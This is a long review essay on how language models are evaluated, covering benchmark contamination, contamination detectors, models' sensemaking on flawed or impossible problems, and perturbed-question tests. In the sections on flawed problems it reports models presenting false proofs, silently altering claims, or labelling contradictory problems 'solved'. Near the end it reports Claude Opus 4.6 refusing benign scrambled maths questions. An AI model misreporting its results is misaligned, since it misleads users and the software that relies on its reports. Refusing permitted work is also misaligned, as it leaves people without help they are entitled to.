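The natural rate used here is too high for MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data. The rate comes from MBPP, whose tasks are so common that people must have written many of them thousands of times. It is also a rate per item, while the effect on the unseen half depends on the total number of duplicates. A model that sees four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries gets 500 in all, or 5% of its training examples. The result is realistic for a benchmark whose items are all as common as MBPP's, but the effect is probably smaller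 for rarer kinds of task.

Spiesberger and colleagues also consider the objection that none of this matters if models are useful. Developers may not need a model that copes with unfamiliar tasks if they can train it on every common one. That is a good answer for someone who only needs common tasks done, just as most people want an accountant to treat their tax return as an exercise. But a high score then doesn't show how well the model would do on a task its developers did not foresee.

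### Training on the test task

Most developers would agree that it is wrong to train on test items. It is less clear what is wrong with preparing a model for the type of task in a test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test during training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer text to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives better benchmark scores. The three researchers don't consider this malpractice, but it makes models hard to compare.

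Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which had only been pretrained. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones for the same amount of training computation. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the newer models led by 19 points. The researchers then finetuned every model on the same practice material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more, and both gaps shrank to half a point.

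A second experiment helps to explain why. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, usually score a model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models were no better than older ones at this. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead almost vanished. If the newer models had memorised MMLU, they should not have gained the same advantage on ARC and HellaSwag from a change of format. More likely, they had learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, while for the older models choosing a letter from a list was itself something of a problem.

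Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare preparing a model for a test with training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise suggest giving every model the same preparation before a test.

Two later papers develop this idea. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without equal preparation. It used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings from different benchmarks agreed. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they agree no more than chance. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with preparation. This means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order roughly 76% of the time without preparation and 88% of the time with it.

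Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared models without a separate set of practice questions. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the answers that earn a reward. The model first trained on one question with a known answer. It then trained on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, and earned a reward whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. Before this preparation, versions of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that various teams had finetuned for mathematical reasoning outscored it by 27 points on average. Afterwards, the lead almost disappeared.

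Wang and Heckel's conclusion that many reported gains in reasoning were gains in familiarity may be too strong. Their preparation also trains models on mathematics problems, so it may have taught the base model some of what the others already knew. They checked that the model did about as well on questions it had not practised on, but those questions came from the same benchmark. One group of models, which had learned from the answers of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead, so at least some training gave models something that a little practice could not.

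Equal preparation makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't help to separate exercises from problems, because practice at the task brings the test closer to being an exercise for every model. The score after preparation may be what a company needs if it will finetune a model for its own work anyway. But that score is less informative than the one before preparation for a tester who wants to know what a model does without a ready method.

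### When the training data are closed

For most models, nobody outside the company that built them can repeat the search that Spiesberger and colleagues did, so researchers have developed detectors that look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. Some check whether the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to an item's exact wording. Others check whether the model can complete an item word for word when given the first part.

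*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used a detector called CoDeC, which shows a model other items from a benchmark, then measures how well the model predicts the next one. Examples of the same kind normally make a text easier to predict. If they make it harder, CoDeC counts the item as memorised. It flagged 28.2% of GSM8K for Qwen3-4B, but only 1.3% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training data predate the benchmark. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the figures were 45.9% and 14.9%.

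The large gaps suggest that Qwen3-4B had been trained on material from both benchmarks. But Pythia's 14.9% is a reason for caution, because Senatorov and colleagues say its training data are older than MATH. Either the detector produces many false positives, or some of these competition problems were already online. They also say that Qwen3-4B could solve much of MATH by recall, but that claim needs more evidence, because a model may recognize a question without recalling the answer.

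They also rewrote GSM8K so that the signs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division stood for other operations. The detector then flagged nothing, which shows that the new text was unfamiliar. But the items kept their structure, so a model that had learned which steps to take could still use that knowledge.

More systematic tests of detectors have been discouraging. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods on 335 detection challenges, and the methods were correct on 201 (60%). Guessing would get about half right if the challenges were evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. No method reliably identified which part of a benchmark a developer had used for training.

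One reason is that a detector has to show that the benchmark is more familiar to a model than similar text the model was certainly not trained on. If the comparison text is newer or in a different style, the detector may pick up that difference instead. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which one family of detectors did little better than chance after researchers removed such differences. It also cites evidence that models sometimes complete a text word for word without having trained on it, so a perfect completion does not prove that the text was in the training data.

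Contamination can also leave no detectable trace. According to the same review, a short period of reinforcement learning can hide the effects of earlier training on test items, and those effects can also fade as a model trains on more text. Most new models go through reinforcement learning, so a clean result for one of them is weak evidence that it did not train on the test items. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) adds that many audits are too small to detect the amount of contamination they are meant to find. A detector run on a few dozen items may have little chance of finding contamination.

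Even a perfect detector of copied text would miss most of what makes an item an exercise for a model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that detectors based on how predictable a text is to the model work less well when the training data contain a paraphrase instead of the original. These detectors are also not designed to detect practice on the same type of task or knowledge of a relevant technique. They can give evidence that a model has seen an item, but not that the item was new to it.

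Some researchers try to remove the effects of contamination instead, by changing how a model generates its answers. They usually judge success by whether the model's average score returns to that of a clean model. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that errors on different questions can cancel out in the average. Suppose a clean model solves one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the corrected model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time, the averages match, but the success rates on both questions are far off. When Hou and colleagues compared the models question by question, they found that earlier methods worked much less well than originally reported. This comparison needs a clean version of the same model, which an outsider testing a commercial system doesn't have.

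Evidence from open data is still some guide to closed models. Many companies train on more text than the Olmo team did, and some generate reworded versions of existing material, so Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training data to contain more duplicates. This is a reasonable guess. An evaluator can safely assume that almost any short, common programming task is an exercise for a leading model. That assumption is less safe for a hard competition problem, and even less so for something like a long generated mystery, unless the developer has trained the model for that benchmark. Dates help a little, because an item written after a model's training ended can't be in the training data, although a semantic duplicate can. To learn more about a particular item, an evaluator has to change it and see how the model does, or replace it with an unpublished one.

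## Do models show the faults Schoenfeld found in students?

Developers train language models partly on large sets of practice tasks with known answers, so their training is a little like the geometry course in New York. Schoenfeld thought such courses could do students a "disservice", and described students who calculated without making sense of the question, gave up early or failed to use what they had just proved. Researchers have reported similar faults in models. The best models of late 2026 seldom answer a senseless question as if nothing were wrong, though other strong models still do. The evidence that models give up early or fail to transfer what they practised is weaker, and much of it comes from older or smaller models.

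### Answering without making sense of the question

In a 1980 study, researchers told first- and second-graders that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children (78%) calculated an answer, such as 26 + 10 = 36. Schoenfeld later called this behaviour "suspension of sensemaking".

In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) gave this question and 286 others to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers marked all 7,175 answers by hand. Of the questions, 213 were standard ones that need only arithmetic on the numbers given. The models got between 86% and 100% of these right, and o3 made no mistakes. Some of these questions came from PISA, an international test for 15-year-olds. Pupils had averaged 41% on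 the PISA questions in the study, and o3 got all of them right.

The models did worse when the answer depended on the real-world situation. One question asks how many 1-metre planks Steve can saw from four planks of 2.5 metres. The planks total 10 metres, but each yields only two whole pieces, so the answer is 8. On questions of this kind, 47% of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers took the situation into account, compared with 85% of o3's. Other questions, like the one about the captain, had no sensible answer, but o3 still calculated one in 29% of cases. Some responses noted that a result was odd but continued with the calculation. For example, GPT-4.1 calculated that Jill had −3 peaches, "which is unusual, but let's continue as per the math".

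Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that models turn the words straight into a calculation without forming any picture of the situation. Part of their argument is that models only predict the next piece of text. But that is true of all five models, so it can't explain why o3 did so much better than GPT-3.5-turbo. Their other explanation, the training material, seems more plausible. Of the 213 earlier studies they reviewed, 146 used GSM8K, and 95 of the 100 GSM8K questions they sampled were standard. Practice on questions like these rewards calculation and almost never rewards checking whether the question makes sense. The results may even overstate the models' ability, because most of the refusals came on questions of the same type as the captain question, which is famous enough that a model could have learned the right response to it from its training data.

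Flaws in advanced mathematics are harder to spot. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents 340 unpublished tasks, mostly at graduate or research level, along with 99 flawed ones. The flaws were unintentional. Contributors had submitted these tasks for the benchmark, and reviewers had rejected them because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no single answer. A model got credit only if it identified what was wrong. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest of the eleven models with 49.5%, ahead of GPT-5 with 43.1% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 41.4%.

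A model can miss such a flaw because it doesn't know enough mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro solved the most sound tasks, but only 30.4% of the 340, so many of the flawed tasks were probably too hard for it as well. Missing a flaw for that reason is different from overlooking that sheep have nothing to do with a captain's age. But lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5 found the most flaws and solved only 9.6% of the sound tasks. To tell lack of knowledge from oversight, a tester needs a sound version and a flawed version of the same task.

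Yang and Wang (2026) built 30 such pairs in mechanics for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. Under the loads in the problem, the left end of the beam would lift by 3.49 mm. In the sound version a gauge shows this lift, but in the flawed version it shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm. The models could report a problem as "solved" or "cannot solve", and nothing in the instructions suggested that a problem might be flawed.

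Three of the 14 models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol) rejected all 30 flawed problems. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected only 3. On 14 of the others, it ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. With the beam, for example, it took the gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Skill at solving sound problems only roughly predicted how many flawed ones a model rejected. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 sound problems but rejected only 7 of the flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

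Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 solved a corrected problem but still reported the original as "solved". AI raters classified these replies, and no human expert has checked their labels. This isn't obviously a fault. *FlowEdit* (2026) argues that a problem with contradictory conditions usually has several reasonable repairs, each with its own answer. Suppose a question asks for the perimeter of a rectangle with sides of 4 cm and 5 cm and an area of 24 cm². The answer is 18 cm if the area is wrong, 20 cm if the 5 is wrong and 19.6 cm if the 4 is wrong. A reply that points out the conflict and answers one version is useful to a person who reads it, but dangerous when software reads only the word "solved" and misses the conflict.

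*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a benchmark from the research platform MathArena that tests whether models will claim to prove something false. It asks them to try to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. On the August 2026 questions, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 replies claimed a proof. In 77 the model said the statement was false, and in the other 91 it said it couldn't prove the statement.

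Not every strong model does this well. An answer gets full marks for calling the claim false and two thirds for admitting failure, so a model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, which means it often presented a false proof or changed the claim without saying so. It scored 83.0% on MathArena's sound research questions that month. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did much worse on the sound questions (45.7%) but better on the false claims (58.0%).

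Current models also fail some questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, and the best five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. The researchers built the benchmark around questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these rates probably understate how well the models do on simple questions in general. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them, so these errors have more to do with perceiving an image than with making sense of a question.

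### Giving up early

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write a long "reasoning trace" before they answer. The test used puzzles that can be made any size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 disks need 255. The models had to list every move.

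Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks but nearly always failed with 8 or more. As the puzzles grew, the models' traces got longer until about when the models began to fail. Then the traces got shorter, even though most were well below the limit of 64,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). This effect, which was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini, looks like a student giving up on seeing a hard question.

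However, the Tower of Hanoi is an exercise for anyone who knows the standard method, just as solving 100 equations in 100 unknowns was for Schoenfeld. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the method, and it didn't help. The models were therefore failing to carry out a long procedure without a slip. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves about 73% of the time but 255 moves only about 8% of the time. Its score can therefore collapse on longer puzzles without any change in how it reasons.

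*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In a preliminary test, several models wrote programs that print the moves for 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. The full list has 32,767 moves and would fit within the output limit of 64,000 tokens only if each move took fewer than two. The limit alone would therefore have stopped the models on the largest puzzles. But it can't explain the failures with 8 disks, where a model had about 250 tokens for each move. The programs also aren't strong evidence of problem solving, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

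Critics also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. That boat can't get six or more pairs across under these rules, so a model would be right to stop.

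But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the version with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training. If so, this result is more relevant to Schoenfeld's distinction than any result from the Tower of Hanoi experiment, because the solution is short and the models had no ready method for finding it.

None of these objections explains why the traces got shorter. A model might write less because it has found no promising approach, or because the full list of moves would be too long to write out. We can't tell which from the length of the trace.

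Results from newer models are mixed. In Yang and Wang's study, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b turned down 14 of the 30 sound problems, and the only reason it gave each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. This is the closest match to Schoenfeld's students, but the other 13 models rarely turned down a sound problem. Son and colleagues also gave some of their tasks to teams of people, who tended to avoid long questions full of notation even when these weren't especially difficult, while the models put in similar effort whatever the length.

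How long a model persists also depends on its settings. At medium reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b solved 18.5% of the 340 Soohak tasks at least once in three attempts. This rose to 26.5% at high effort and 29.7% with a larger token allowance. Some current systems can keep going on very hard problems. Kelly and colleagues, for example, mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But these studies didn't repeat the puzzle experiment, so they don't show whether newer models also write less when a puzzle gets too big for them.

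### Carrying practice over to new tasks

Schoenfeld could not control what his students had practised before he met them. With a model, researchers can choose the practice tasks and then test it on something related. *OMEGA* (2025) does this for mathematics with three kinds of test:

- An exploratory test uses a practised method on a larger case, such as a polygon with 12 sides after practice on octagons.
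- A compositional test combines methods that the model has practised separately, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials and finding the roots of a polynomial.
- A transformative test needs a new approach, such as working backwards after practice on going through cases one by one.

After practice on octagons, the 12-sided polygon is still an exercise, though a longer one. The compositional tests are closer to problems, like Yeo's rhombus task. The transformative tests are problems for any solver that has only the practised approach. Extra training helped Alibaba's Qwen models most on the exploratory tests, less on the compositional ones and hardly at all on the transformative ones. Schoenfeld would have expected the same of students. However, results from limited practice on a few kinds of task are weak evidence about a leading model that has practised thousands.

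How well a model handles changed rules also depends on how it was trained. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares supervised finetuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning (RL). In one experiment, models played a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, models learned to navigate city streets using compass directions and were then tested with "left" and "right". What the models learned through RL carried over to the changed rules, but what they learned through SFT did not.

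The title is a little too strong. The models first needed supervised finetuning to answer in a consistent format, so the paper compares supervised finetuning alone with supervised finetuning followed by reinforcement learning. The transfer was also modest, since a player who understands the card game needs no new method when a king becomes worth 13.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks to the training examples to explain the difference, and proposes filtering the supervised finetuning data to narrow the gap. It also cites small models that learned from a stronger model's answers and reasoned better than models trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised practice can improve results on unseen items, as it did with the MuSR murder mysteries, but that gain may have been shallow generalisation.

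Dekoninck and colleagues tried supervised finetuning on research mathematics. They collected almost 6,000 questions from older papers, had a larger Qwen model answer them, and trained the small Qwen3.5-2B on the answers. On newer questions, the small model improved by 2.8 percentage points at finding final answers and by 10.6 points at deciding whether a claim was true or false. The newer questions came from different papers, so the model was not simply recalling results. But they were the same two types as the training questions, so this gain may be shallow too.

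### Similar errors, different causes

Schoenfeld attributed his students' faults to their beliefs about mathematics. But even students' answers don't reliably show what they believe. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that children who add the sheep and the goats may know that the result makes no sense but think they are expected to give a number in a mathematics lesson.

Something similar may happen in models. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, gave six open models 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 versions that lacked essential information or contradicted it. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, that uses the numbers a model computes internally while working on a problem to predict whether the problem is solvable. They compared the probe's prediction with the conclusion in the model's written reasoning.

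Google's Gemma 4 31B received the unsolvable problems in English with instructions only to solve them step by step. The probe and the text agreed in only 27% of cases. When the instructions also allowed the model to call a problem unsolvable, they agreed in 76%. The model often seems to have contained the information that something was wrong while it kept working towards a solution. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues call this internal signal a "Solvability Belief", which is too strong a name. The probe was trained on the correct labels, so it shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe might also have detected traces of editing in the altered problems.

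Yang and Wang found a similar effect when they changed only the form that models used to report their answers. In a second round with four Claude models, one version of the form again offered "solved" or "cannot solve". The other offered "solved" or "flawed" and asked for the type of flaw and a reason.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected: "cannot solve" form | Flawed problems rejected: "flawed" form | Sound problems solved: "cannot solve" form | Sound problems solved: "flawed" form |
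|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

With the new form, Opus 4.8 went from missing most of the flaws to missing none, so it already had the knowledge to find them. The form may have worked partly by prompting the models to check, since Opus 4.8 had not mentioned a flaw in most of its earlier misses. But three of the models solved fewer of the sound problems with the new form. Students might respond to such a form as well, and some of the pupils who wrote "31 remainder 12" for the army buses might have answered differently if the answer sheet had asked whether the answer made sense.

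A settled belief is even less likely to explain why Opus 5's results varied so much. In three earlier runs with the "cannot solve" form, it rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 flawed problems. About a day later, it rejected only 12. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic changed the model in between or whether its results simply vary that much.

Schoenfeld thought that students' beliefs about mathematics come from their tasks and tests. This explanation applies to models better than the beliefs themselves do. Most mathematics benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so guessing never lowers the score. Yang and Wang mention this as one possible reason models answer flawed questions, although they didn't test it. If developers train models under the same scoring rule, a model can learn to answer every question without having any beliefs about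 mathematics.

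## Can changing familiar questions expose a memorised procedure?

An evaluator who can't see a model's training data can still change a familiar question and check whether the model solves the new version. If the model solves the original but fails the altered version, it may have memorised the answer or a procedure for reaching it. What a failure means depends on what the evaluator changed.

Suppose the original question is how many ways there are to write 10 as a sum of 1s and 2s, where order matters. Every such sum ends in 1 or 2. If it ends in 1, the rest adds up to 9, and if it ends in 2, the rest adds up to 8. So the count for 10 is the count for 9 plus the count for 8. Mathematicians call a rule like this a recurrence. There is one way to make 1 and two ways to make 2, so the counts for 1 through 10 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and 89, and the answer is 89.

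If the evaluator replaces 10 with 12, the recurrence still works and gives 233. This is a same-method variant, a changed question that the original method still solves. If the evaluator keeps 10 but ignores the order of the numbers, the sums differ only in how many 2s they contain. There can be from zero to five 2s, so the answer is 6. This is a changed-method variant, a question that looks similar but that the original method gets wrong.

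A model that has memorised only the number 89 will fail both variants. A model that has learned the recurrence will get 233, because the question about 12 is still an exercise for it. Same-method variants can therefore distinguish a memorised answer from a learned procedure, but not a learned procedure from problem solving. Changed-method variants test whether the model stops using the procedure when it no longer applies. A model that passes them still may not have solved a problem in Schoenfeld's sense, because it may also have a ready method for unordered sums.

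The wrong answers can be more informative than the score. A model that answers 5 to the unordered version has probably only left out the sum with no 2s. A model that answers 89 has either recalled the old answer or used the recurrence where it doesn't apply. The evaluator can tell these apart by asking for the number of unordered sums of 12. The right answer is 7, recall would give 89, and the recurrence would give 233.

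The unordered version is also easier than the original, since anyone can list its six sums. If a model solves the original and then answers 89 to the unordered version, added difficulty can't explain the error, as it could with most published variants.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the method widely known with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of the primary-school word problems in GSM8K into templates, then used the templates to make 50 new sets of the same 100 problems with different names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the model's scores on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

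Mirzadeh and colleagues also added conditions to some questions. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A longer version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill over $10, which makes the answer $18. Scores fell as they added more conditions. They concluded that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning, but the drop in scores is weak evidence for this because a longer calculation is harder for anyone.

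Even the drops on questions of the same length are less certain than they looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models had a statistically significant drop, meaning one that chance would rarely produce. The new versions also had larger numbers than the originals, and four of the eight drops were no longer significant once the researchers allowed for this. Microsoft's small Phi-2 stopped losing points when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably with the arithmetic. Only two models had drops for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

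A real drop can fail to reach statistical significance, and a test based on 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. The drops in 21 of the 25 models are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly all the models would have dropped together.

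*GSM-Symbolic* tested models on maths questions with an added detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Adding such details cut one small model's score by more than 65%.

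The models may have had a reason to use the extra information. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment. Since the original questions with extra sentences were never public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 added sentences to be irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a basketball player's shots had turned out to be worth two points instead of three. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study when all 945 sentences were used, but by at most 2 percentage points for each of the three models tested when only the 117 were used. One of those models was GPT-4o, which had dropped from 94.9% to 63.0% in the original study, so the smaller drop can't be entirely due to testing newer models.

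This seriously weakens the original finding, although the filter may have removed too much. The most distracting sentences are those that seem relevant, so GPT-5.5 probably removed some of them along with the ambiguous ones. The post also defends answers like 185, arguing that nobody would mention the small fruit unless it mattered. The children who calculated the captain's age may have made a similar guess about what the questioner wanted.

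Some recent open models still seem to have trouble with new numbers. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, changed the numbers in GSM8K questions but kept them small. The scores of three models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, fell by 12 to 26 points. On two sets of simpler questions, their scores mostly stayed near or above 98%.

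However, Barker and colleagues started from questions that a model had already answered correctly, so some drop was inevitable. A model that gets each question right 95% of the time will miss about 5% of them on a second attempt, even if nothing has changed. That effect is too small to explain a drop of 26 points, but the team generated the new questions automatically, and errors in them might explain part of it. An automatic generator has more opportunities to make a mistake in a longer question, which could be one reason the simpler sets had smaller drops.

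### Rewriting Putnam problems

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) tested how renaming variables affects models' answers to much harder problems. They took 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, and made four versions of each, replacing the variable names with, for example, unrelated nouns or random letters. The typical model failed about 40% of the problems it had solved before the renaming. But scores rarely fell by more than 5 points, so the models must also have solved many problems that they had previously missed. Looking only at the problems solved at first would therefore greatly exaggerate the drop in overall performance.

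Hao and colleagues also made a fifth version of each problem, which keeps the plan of the solution but changes the setting and the answer. One problem asks for the proportions that give a buoy the greatest volume for a fixed surface area. The original buoy includes two cones, and the new one has a single, shorter cone. In both versions, the solver writes down the volume and the surface area, eliminates one variable, differentiates and checks the extreme cases. The new version is therefore a same-method variant, though it takes more work to recognise than a question with new numbers.

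Scores on these rewritten problems fell by about 10 points on average across 18 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, dropped from 78.4% to 63.5%. Hao and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply a plan in a new setting. But many of the rewritten problems are also harder than the originals. The original buoy has a neat ratio of height to radius, 2√5/5, while finding the ratio for the new one requires solving an awkward cubic equation.

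To test this objection, they had another model compare each pair without telling it which version was the original. It judged 487 of the rewritten problems harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On the pairs judged about the same, the average score fell by only 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%. The originals in these pairs were harder, so scores had less room to fall, but the drop also shrank as a share of the original score, from about 35% to 16%. Added difficulty therefore seems to explain much of the drop but not all of it, if the judge was right about which pairs were equally hard.

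Chance doesn't explain the rest. When the researchers gave a sample to the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it solved 24 of 76 problems only in their original form and 6 only in their rewritten form. They don't report how many of those 24 had become harder.

### When the score doesn't drop

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, kept the mathematics the same but scrambled the text. They altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, in 13 ways. Some versions reverse the word order, and others mix the letters of two problems or run the text up and down the columns of a grid. Nearly every version came with instructions for undoing the change.

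OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%.

The results do not show that AIME items are problems, in Schoenfeld's sense, for GPT-5.4. Once a model has unscrambled the text, it has the original item, and these items were public before GPT-5.4 came out. A model that had memorised every solution could therefore get full marks. We can also learn little about memorised procedures from the weaker models' failures, because many came from trouble reading the text. On the 2024 items, Qwen3 scored 16% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but about 1% when it ran up and down the columns.

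A steady score on questions with new numbers can also have several causes. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and variants, so later models may have trained on them. A model that hasn't seen the variants may have trained on semantic duplicates, and a worked solution to the original question is enough to teach the method. Or the model may have a flexible grasp of arithmetic, which is what most users want. In each case the variant remains an exercise, as Milne's questions did for his pupils when the price changed.

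Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the 100 questions behind *GSM-Symbolic* more mildly, with paraphrases, typing errors and new layouts. The stronger models among the four tested still performed well, though all four often calculated an answer when the question had an impossible premise. Surface changes can still expose weaknesses in smaller models, but they no longer distinguish much between the best ones, so a test for those models has to change the method needed to solve the question.

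### Changing the method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains both kinds of variant, called "simple" and "hard" perturbations, for 279 of the hardest items in MATH, a set of competition problems. Twelve PhD students made the smallest edits they could and ensured that every new answer differed from the old one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 18 models tested.

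| Model | Original | Same-method variant | Changed-method variant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Same-method variants can still help detect memorised items, as MetaMath's results show. MATH has separate training and test sets. MetaMath scored 32.3% on original items from the training set but 7.3% on their same-method variants. For items from the test set, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the variants. Since the score on test items did not fall, the variants were not much harder in themselves. MetaMath had apparently learned many of the training items without learning a method that worked on new numbers.

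Seventeen of the 18 models lost more than 10 points on the changed-method variants. But the PhD students deliberately wrote variants that require harder mathematics, so a drop would be likely even for a model that had memorised nothing. We need to look at the errors to find out how often models failed because they used the old method.

In one original item, ten people sit at a round table, three of them give presentations, and the task is to find the probability that those three sit next to each other. Of the 120 possible groups of three seats, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the variant, the three present in order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter is in the middle in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the variant in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its wrong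 attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12, while its other mistakes had different causes.

The variant also shows that a changed question may require only a partly different method. A solver can still use the old method to get 1/12, then divide by three. The unordered sums of 1s and 2s are a cleaner test, because the recurrence doesn't help with them at all.

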